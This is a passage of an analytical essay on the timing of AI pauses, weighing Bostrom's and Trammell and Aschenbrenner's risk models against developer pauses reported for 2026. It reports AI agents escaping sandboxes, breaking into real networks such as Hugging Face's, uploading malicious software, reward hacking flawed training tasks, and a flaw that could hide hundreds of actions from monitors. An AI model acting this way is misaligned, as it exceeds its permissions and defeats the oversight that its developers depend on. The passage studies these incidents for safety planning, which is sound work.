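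Suppose that capable systems are five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work lowers it by 5% a year until they arrive. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best policy in the model is to pause for about nine months once the systems arrive, which puts the launch 5.8 years from now at a risk of 9.4%. If developers could build the system immediately, the best policy is to do so and then pause for 16 months, which puts the launch 1.3 years from now at a risk of 10.5%.

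Speeding up saves four and a half years and adds about one percentage point of risk. The faster route is better in Bostrom's model because the model includes ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting, and at a death rate of 2.5% a year, around 11% of the people alive would die in four and a half years. When capable systems are twenty years away, the best choice in the model can be to bring the launch forward by almost 13 years, even if the initial risk is 80%.

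The recommendation changes if the only aim is humanity's survival. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the slower route gives a 90.1% chance of success and the faster one 89.4%. Under Binder's rule, the best pause for a capable system with a 20% risk would be about 33 years instead of 16 months, even with the same burst and slowdown in progress. The case for a short pause therefore depends on counting ordinary deaths as well as on these phases of progress.

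The faster route also assumes that developers will pause before launching once they have a working system. If competition would force them to launch immediately, rushing gives up the early safety research without gaining the later burst. In the example, an immediate launch would carry the full 20% risk.

### Letting test results set the date

A safe system needs a shorter pause than a dangerous one, but a fixed pause is set before anyone knows which kind the system is. Bostrom's version with safety tests avoids this problem by basing the launch date on the test results.

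He assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it first becomes available, and that its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, with an average of 50%. In his scenario with 5% yearly progress after the burst, the best fixed plan is to wait 3.9 years whatever the true risk. With tests, the average wait is 1.4 years if the risk started at 1%, 2.7 years if it started at 20%, and 8.9 years if it started at 99%.

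In this scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by more than a year and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress after the burst is 10% a year, testing instead shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. This is still an improvement under Bostrom's model, because the benefits arrive sooner and most launches happen when the results look good. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe might disagree. The overall gains are small, at most 3.6% of the value of the outcome, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

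Real tests may also be less reliable than his. If a system has a constant 50% risk and also a 50% chance of failing each test, it would pass five independent tests only 3% of the time. But if all five tests cannot detect the same flaw, the system passes every time, and five passes give no more assurance than one.

Something like this happened to the AI company Anthropic in 2026, when it discovered that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to take place in a simulation. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says that its checks before release hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

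### Why conditional forecasts don't measure the effect of delay

Another possible source of evidence is forecasts of catastrophe that depend on when advanced AI arrives. Even if forecasters expect an early arrival to be more dangerous than a late one, the difference may not equal the benefit of waiting.

Even if AI is more dangerous when it arrives early, delaying it may not make it safer, because whatever makes it arrive early may also make it dangerous. Suppose there are two possibilities. In one, developers can reach advanced AI by enlarging systems that nobody understands, so it arrives by 2032 with a 35% risk. In the other, they need a much better theory of how such systems work, so it arrives after 2050 with a 10% risk. An accurate forecaster would then give a 35% risk for early arrival and 10% for late arrival. But if a treaty delayed AI by twenty years in the first case, the risk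 would still be 35% unless people used the time to reduce it.

The comparison can also make delay look worse than it is. A war could both delay AI and leave governments less willing to cooperate. A high risk in that case wouldn't show that a peaceful pause would be dangerous.

It would be more useful to ask forecasters how the risk would change if governments stopped the training of larger models for five years, starting now. Their answers would still be judgments, like the figures in Gan's model of a month's pause, but they would at least be about the effect of delay.

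### What developers did with their pauses in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI interrupted parts of their own AI development. This was the closest thing to a direct test of whether extra time makes the transition safer. Most of the interruptions affected *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| Developer and time | What stopped | Length | Main work during the pause |
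|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks used for training | About a month | Checking and repairing the tasks |
| Anthropic, summer | Training on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks | Building live monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Isolating systems and extending monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Attacking and repairing its own defences |
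| Anthropic, from November | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks | Improving security and alignment |

The April freeze is the clearest evidence that time can help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Some tasks were broken, and others gave high scores to models that cheated instead of doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. Anthropic put these tasks back into use only after repairing them.

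To investigate what such flaws can do, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor the publicly released models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. This links the flaws Anthropic repaired to dangerous behaviour, so the month probably did reduce a real risk. The size of the reduction is unknown, because training on a high concentration of bad tasks is much worse than training on the ordinary mixture. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings during the checks, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its incidents.

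OpenAI's summer pause came after its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

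During those two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its isolated environments and extended its monitoring to more kinds of work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so making models safer takes continued spending as well as time.

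OpenAI later reported that in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra also refused 91.5% of the harmful hacking requests in another set of tests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures can't show what two weeks achieved, because they compare two different models and OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for the improvement. OpenAI also designed the first set of tests after it knew how the attack had happened, so the results may be weak evidence about failures it hasn't yet seen.

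In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again and set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

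Serious weaknesses came to light during the September pause, only weeks after the summer one, which suggests that OpenAI still had useful work to do. It also shows that finishing a planned pause doesn't guarantee safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in a review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

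### How much this says about the rate of progress

Better sandboxes and monitors mostly reduce interim risk. They may help with advanced AI too, but a more capable system might get around them. Repairing training tasks and teaching models to respect limits are more likely to lower the transition risk, because developers can use the same methods on later models. So although the pauses show that a few weeks can produce useful safety work, we can't tell from them how much safer a superintelligence would be after another year.

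Some evidence supports Bostrom's claim that researchers learn quickly from a real system. In July 2026, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour in an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. Existing tests had missed the behaviour, but staff noticed it during limited, monitored use. They suspended access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, improved the model and its safeguards, and restored access. However long they had worked on the old tests beforehand, they might not have found the problem. But they found it by running a model that was already misbehaving, which would be much more dangerous with a superintelligence.

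Anthropic compared models more directly by simulating its most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks better training tasks explain the improvement, and it found that adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning behind the incident.

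These results don't show that safety research more than halves the risk with each new model. Mythos 5 performed unusually badly on these behaviours, so an ordinary successor would probably have looked better anyway. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, and nobody knows how they would act outside one. Anthropic also couldn't find a single cause of the original problem. A 30% rate is still alarming, and other kinds of misbehaviour could rise even as this one falls.

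Models also change while researchers study them. Anthropic says that monitoring models and preventing reward hacking both get harder as models advance. This strengthens the case for slowing the growth of capabilities while safety work continues, rather than only delaying releases.

### The delay that began in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more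 than a few months ahead of one another.

Six weeks is much less substantial in the timing models. If safety work lowers the launch risk by 10% a year, six weeks would reduce a 20% risk to about 19.8%. At Bostrom's fastest rate, 70% a year, six weeks would reduce it to 17.4%, but he expects that rate only once AGI-capable systems exist.

How Anthropic uses the extra time could matter more than its length. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, though that number doesn't show how many remain or how dangerous they are. Smaller experiments are continuing, and Amodei concedes that they will make up for some of the delay.

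Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This resembles Bostrom's late pause, since researchers will have the real system to study, but it is far shorter than the 3.6 months he assumes for the burst.

Amodei says Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its security in January. This is closer to Bostrom's policy of responding to results than a fixed date would be, although Anthropic will judge its own progress while its competitors keep working.

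## Whether faster technological progress lowers total risk

Delaying or hastening AI may also change how fast other technologies arrive. If AI speeds up research in general, delaying it leaves humanity with today's weapons and defences for longer. Using a model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely in the end, even if new technology raises the danger at first. Some people have used this result to argue for building AI quickly, but it supports that argument only under further conditions.

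### Passing through danger quickly

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level has dangerous features, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protective ones, such as good vaccines. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly hazard at that level, and v(A) the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. Faster progress means less time at each level, so the cumulative risk is

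H = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA.

To calculate H, one divides the hazard at each level of technology by the speed of passing through it, then adds the results. Suppose humanity faces 50 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and then 100 years at 0.3% a year before technology makes it safe. H is 0.35, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If technology advanced twice as fast, H would be 0.175 and the chance would be 16%.

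The faster path reaches the dangerous stage 25 years earlier. People alive at the time would see the hazard triple sooner and might well blame growth, even though growth had lowered the total risk. But if a spurt of progress later fades and technology ends up where it would have been anyway, the spurt may only have added time at a more dangerous level.

A temporary acceleration in technological progress can lower total risk only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough for long-run survival to be possible. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain with or without the acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible by making the hazard rate fall fast enough that its total over time is finite.

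If technology stagnates permanently, the hazard stays constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again. If this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

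### Why richer societies might become safer

This version gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for safety, either by banning risky technologies or by paying for protection such as pandemic detection. The hazard is now

δ = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology therefore doubles the hazard if nobody responds, while giving up 10% of consumption cuts the hazard by 19%.

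A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so the planner accepts the danger. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Some have found the same pattern in models of pollution.

The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In the simulation γ is 1.5, so doubling someone's consumption makes a further dollar worth about a third as much to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence suggests that γ is above 1, in which case the hazard eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, people continue to value extra consumption so highly that catastrophe is certain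 even under the best policy.

Growth also has to stay fast enough. If technology improved by the same amount every year, people would get richer forever, but too slowly to avoid catastrophe. With the simulation's parameter values, avoiding it requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

The simulation starts from a present hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years to a little under 0.2% a year, then falls slowly, eventually by about 0.4% of its current value each year. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely in this simulation, and nearly all of the remaining danger comes after the peak.

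Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that all technology leaps forward by ten years overnight. With growth of 2% a year, that is a jump of about 22%. Humanity skips the risk of the next decade, which is

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1)/0.02 ≈ 0.011.

The chance of survival is multiplied by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it from 65% to 65.7%.

That is a small gain for such a large change. In the earlier example of a 20% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year, one year of safety research lowers the risk by two percentage points, about three times the gain from the whole ten-year leap. If the hazard were a tenth as high throughout, which is closer to forecasters' estimates, the leap would add only about 0.1 points.

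The benefit also arrives late, because growth makes the world more dangerous before it makes it safer. If progress stopped today and the hazard stayed at 0.1%, humanity would have a better chance of surviving each of the next two centuries than on the simulated path. Stagnation becomes worse only later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in a presentation of the paper that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

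Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to the *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad considered it the best argument for the time of perils, but objected that it treated consumption as the source of the risk when technology is the more plausible source. In the newer model the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

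It answers that objection but leaves a more basic assumption in place. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β above α, which means a society could always lower its hazard by spending all of its extra wealth on safety. They acknowledge that growth doesn't lead to safety if some future weapon is so easy to make that no amount of spending can keep up with it. When β is no greater than α, the only way to avoid catastrophe in their model is for consumption to fall to zero, which they regard as destroying civilization by other means.

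### When the danger comes from progress itself

Danger may also come from developing a technology rather than having it, as when a laboratory creates a new virus or a company trains an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this transition risk with a yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology. The table shows the effect on a stretch of progress that carries a cumulative risk of 0.10 at the original speed, assuming safety policy doesn't change.

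| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Time taken | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Half | 0.07 |
| 1 | Twice as high | Half | 0.10 |
| 2 | Four times as high | Half | 0.20 |

When ζ is 1, the risk from each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way, as in the earlier example of ten successive models that each carry a 1% risk. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in his model of AI risk.

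When ζ is below 1, experiments are safer close together than far apart, which could happen if fast progress leads to a remedy soon after a dangerous invention. They are more dangerous close together when ζ is above 1, perhaps because the people who check for problems can't keep up. Before its freeze in April 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, which suggests that ζ is above 1 for parts of AI development. But nobody has measured ζ for AI, and one company's backlog is weak evidence about the whole field.

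Stopping can lower transition risk even when slowing down does not. If ζ is 1 and developers stop after three of those ten models, the risk is 3% instead of 9.6%. If they build all ten at half the speed, the risk is still 9.6%. For transition risk alone, a complete stop is the safest choice whenever ζ is above zero, even when going slower would be more dangerous than going faster.

A complete stop still leaves state risk in place. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* pictured humanity at the foot of a "risk mountain", with little danger now but a very high peak to cross before reaching safety, and suggested that staying put might be better than climbing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe, but if the risk is 0.001% a year, the expected wait is 100,000 years. They acknowledge that if growth never leads to safety,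 stagnation at a low risk can give humanity a much longer expected life than growth.

When both kinds of risk are present and ζ is above 1, some intermediate speed is safest. Suppose ζ is 2 and a stretch of technological progress would take a century at today's speed. If the state risk over that century adds up to 0.10 and the transition risk to 0.025, doubling the speed lowers the total from 0.125 to 0.10, but quadrupling today's speed brings it back to 0.125. If the transition risk at today's speed is instead 0.40, the total is 0.50, and halving the speed lowers it to 0.40.

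In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". Permanent stagnation is therefore typically not the safest option, but the world might already be moving faster than the safest rate, in which case slowing down would reduce long-term risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, overlooks this when it concludes that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk, even though it quotes a passage from the revision explaining that faster growth can raise transition risk.

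Under a good policy, the planner gives up more consumption for safety when faster progress raises the hazard. Acceleration then lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values, this policy response raises the limit on ζ from 1 to 5.

This very lenient limit depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Suppose two risky experiments need the same safeguard, which costs half of society's consumption while it operates. Running the experiments together means society pays for the safeguard once instead of twice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the realistic example of wastewater monitoring, where one system can detect pathogens from any number of laboratories, and contrast it with safety equipment that every laboratory must buy separately. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 seems closer to the laboratory equipment, because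 its cost rises with the amount of activity it covers.

The higher limit also applies only once society is giving up consumption for safety. In the simulation, this doesn't begin for about 25 years, and the limit is still 1 until then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider that feature unappealing and show that small changes to the model would remove it. They also say that their treatment of transition risk isn't thorough.

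### Speeding up AI alone

These results apply when faster progress brings forward everything that affects the hazard by the same amount. Building AI sooner meets this condition only if it brings the safeguards forward by as much as the dangers.

Suppose a superintelligence is due to launch in five years, by which time safety research will have cut its launch risk from 20% to 11.8%, the same rate of progress as in the earlier examples. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has an 87.8% chance of surviving. If everything, including safety research, suddenly advances by five years, the launch happens now at a risk of 11.8%, and the chance of survival rises by 0.4 percentage points to 88.2%. If only the AI advances, the launch happens now at a risk of 20%, and the chance of survival falls by almost eight points to 80%.

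It is easy to confuse the case for faster growth in general with the case for faster AI. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article whose subtitle calls faster AI "the solution to AI risk", presents the paper as a version of the argument that growth makes societies rich and capable enough to deal with their problems. Growth in general may do this, but an AI that arrives before anyone can control it could cause harm before the wealth appears.

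Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful. They list three beliefs that together would lead someone who cares only about total risk to prefer faster AI:

- AI will soon carry out or speed up technological development across the board.
- The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

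They add that the argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow particular kinds of AI. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto for technological optimism could be read as opposing almost any sacrifice for safety, but they say their paper does not support that view. In their model, growth lowers risk partly by leading to severe regulation sooner.

AI probably won't speed up everything, because some safeguards depend on calendar time. AI might shorten a year of programming to a week, but legislatures would still need time to debate laws, and inspectors would still need months to see how systems behave in use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct an extreme case in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2), however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative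 risk is 2, and humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving. If it grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments do far too little about existential risk, even by ordinary standards that give the distant future little weight. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this argument as a challenge to the assumption about the quality of policy, but they maintain that slowing technology lowers the risk from existing technologies only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth.

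AI could plausibly meet that condition. The planner in the model weighs the whole loss from a catastrophe against the consumption given up for safety. But a company or government deciding when to launch may accept more risk than humanity should, and more wealth alone doesn't correct that.

Governments and funders can also change which technologies come first. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise, supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down science as a whole. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* likewise distinguishes steering research from slowing it, and suggests that several years of steering could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. It also notes that richer societies tend to choose safety over growth, and takes this as a reason to give safety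 more weight now. The same economic reasoning can therefore support both safety work and acceleration. For AI, the case for safety work looks better because the gains from general acceleration are so small.

### Whether progress brings the end forward

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the chance that humanity ever suffers a catastrophe. Faster progress could leave that chance unchanged and still do harm by making a catastrophe happen sooner. Ord explores this possibility in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought.

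Ord imagines a burst of progress that leaves science, the economy, institutions and moral attitudes all a year ahead of where they would have been. If life keeps improving, every later year is better than it would have been. This is the usual economic case for progress. He objects that humanity won't last forever, so the value of the burst depends on what finally ends it.

If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, such as when an asteroid strikes, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the much higher final quality. But if progress itself causes the end, perhaps through an invention that destroys everyone soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year earlier, so humanity loses a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches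 the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Suppose quality of life rises by 1% a year and humanity has about a century left. The last year is then about 2.7 times as good as this one. Advancing progress by a year always loses the present year, and it gains a final year only if the end date is fixed, so that faster progress doesn't bring it forward. On average, it is worthwhile if the chance of a fixed date is above about 37%. Natural hazards are rare compared with man-made ones, which makes a fixed date less likely, at least if the end comes soon.

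Ord thinks economists have tended to miss the problem because their models usually assume that progress continues forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. Many also discount future welfare, which makes getting benefits sooner look good even if people get less in total. He doesn't conclude that advancing progress is bad, and he leaves open which kind of ending is more likely.

When ζ is 1, doubling the speed of progress leaves the total transition risk the same. Ord's argument implies that the speedup can still do harm, because it matters when humanity is destroyed as well as whether it is. If one of the experiments is going to destroy humanity, it does so in half the time, and the people alive lose the years in between. Faster progress has a compensating benefit if it also reduces the time spent exposed to nuclear war and other state risks.

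Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument could partly fill the gap that Ord identifies, because in their model faster progress can prevent humanity's end as well as hasten it. Ord considers the similar possibility that progress brings forward protection against natural dangers, but points out that there is little natural risk to remove and that progress seems to be adding larger risks of its own. Answering this objection requires arguing that wealth and technology will also reduce the man-made risks. The Kuznets curve includes such a decline, but nobody has yet observed it for existential risk.

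Ord's argument does not favour stasis either, because a civilization that stopped improving might be worse off than one that kept improving and ended earlier. Protecting progress from collapse could therefore be worthwhile even if hastening it is not. If advancing everything together were bad but advancing some parts were good, advancing the rest alone would be even worse than advancing everything. Ord suggests that this might mean boosting moral and institutional progress while delaying some technological, economic and scientific progress.

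## The danger of a long period with powerful but limited AI

A pause in AI development stops people from building stronger systems but leaves the existing ones in use. If those systems make it easier to spread a pathogen, break into computer networks, start a war or seize a government, each year of the pause adds interim risk to the older background risk. Bostrom lists this prolonged exposure among the ways a pause could backfire, because more advanced AI might have helped to reduce the dangers of existing AI.

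Living for ten years with AI that adds 0.05% a year to the chance of catastrophe carries the same total risk as living for one year with AI that adds 0.5%. The stage at which development pauses can therefore matter as much as the length of the pause.

### Choosing where to stop

Adding interim risk to the background hazard δ accounts for it in Binder's rule. The table shows the effect, assuming a background hazard of 0.01% a year, an initial launch risk of 20%, and safety progress of 10% a year.

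| Interim risk per year | Risk at which to go ahead | Best wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 29 years | 95.8% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 19 years | 91.5% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8 years | 84.0% |

Launching immediately gives an 80% chance, so waiting is worthwhile in every row. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the interim risk reaches about 2.5% a year.

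Stopping earlier keeps the interim risk low, but it also leaves safety researchers with weaker systems to study. Suppose AI adds no interim risk if development stops early, and research lowers the 20% launch risk by 5% a year after an early stop or 10% a year after a late one. For a ten-year pause, stopping late is better only if the stronger systems add less than about 0.5% a year in interim risk. For a one-year pause, the limit is a little over 1%. This supports Bostrom's preference for keeping a late pause short.

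Nobody has measured interim risk as a yearly chance of existential catastrophe. The evidence is about particular AI abilities, and most of the harms it covers fall far short of extinction.

### Help with biological weapons

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI could enable mass killing by people who now lack the skill for it. Someone able to make and release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career to lose, and such people rarely want to kill at random. A disturbed loner may want to but doesn't know how. An AI that guided him through each step and helped when something went wrong would give him the ability. Amodei reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

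In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of help works in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out the methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

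The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures gave some sign of a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less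 weight than the main result.

The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions but often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents when participants had to assemble DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025. The trial's range still includes a doubling of success, the lower of Anthropic's figures, but not a tripling. The trial is weak evidence about a pause that begins now, because such a pause would leave much newer models in use. An attacker could also spend longer than the trial's eight weeks.

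Forecasts are more worrying. The specialists in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over a ten-year pause, that raises the chance of at least one such epidemic from 3% to 14%. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on written tests of this kind, so AI may already meet this condition. But their trial shows that a good test score doesn't guarantee much help in the laboratory.

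Amodei thinks the best objection to these fears is about motive. A biological attack takes months of patience, may infect the attacker, and can't easily target particular people, so the loners whom AI would help most may never attempt one. He considers this flimsy protection, because only one person needs to have the motive. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as the ability becomes widespread, but he sees a serious risk accumulating across millions of people and a few years, which makes it a state risk.

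The effect on existential risk is much harder to judge. If one in 1,000 of these epidemics led to extinction or permanent collapse, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would add about 0.001% a year, roughly the bottom of the range for the background hazard. If one in 20 did, it would add 0.06%. The lower figure seems more accurate for an epidemic that kills just over 100,000 people, but AI might also make much worse pathogens possible.

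### Cyber attacks and unauthorized actions

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for them to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

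A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The model also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten attempts.

The improvement between April and May suggests that a pause might not freeze AI at its current level. Mythos Preview also did better with more computing power per attempt, and its performance was still rising at the limit AISI set. If governments banned only the training of new frontier models, developers could keep refining their existing ones and users could run them for longer. Interim risk might then grow throughout the pause.

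The starting date could matter even more. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. If the trend continued, stopping a year later would leave the world with AI that could handle tasks about six times as long. AISI warns that the trend isn't a forecast. The estimates for long tasks rest on only six examples, and the newest models were close to the limit of what the tests could measure.

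The ranges were also easier to attack than many real networks because they had no active defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, and that GPT-5.5 was about as good on various cyber tests. Mythos Preview was therefore less exceptional, but at least two companies had models this capable.

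In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents broke into real networks, which shows that interim risk doesn't require a malicious user. These incidents can't be used to estimate the yearly risk of a global catastrophe, because none came close to one and both companies changed their safeguards afterwards. But they do affect what a useful pause would cover, since a ban on training alone would still let companies run the agents they already had.

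Amodei considers cyber attacks much less likely than biological ones to kill people on a large scale. Cyber attacks probably contribute to existential risk indirectly. For example, a thief could steal the weights of a dangerous model, or an attack on military networks could start a war.

### War and seizures of power

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state would probably sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seemed close to giving the rival lasting dominance. The state might begin with cyber attacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They hoped the threat of sabotage would deter any state from seeking such dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

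Even if deterrence usually works, it carries a state risk, because each year gives governments another chance to misread a rival's actions. A pause could lower that risk by removing the reason for a preventive strike. But this works only if governments can check that the others have stopped, and Bostrom warns that accusations of cheating might lead to conflict.

The nuclear experts' forecast of extinction by 2100 is equivalent to a risk of about 0.007% a year. If rivalry over AI tripled that risk, it would be about 0.02% a year, still well within the range given earlier for the background hazard. Such rivalry alone would therefore shorten the optimal wait, but there would still be a case for waiting. War would matter far more on a person-affecting view.

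AI could also help a small group take over a country, a danger that Forethought examined in a 2025 report on coups. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Amodei points out that a government with capable enough AI wouldn't need their cooperation. He describes swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen, surveillance that could find dissenters by reading everyone's messages, and personal AI companions that could shape their users' opinions over years.

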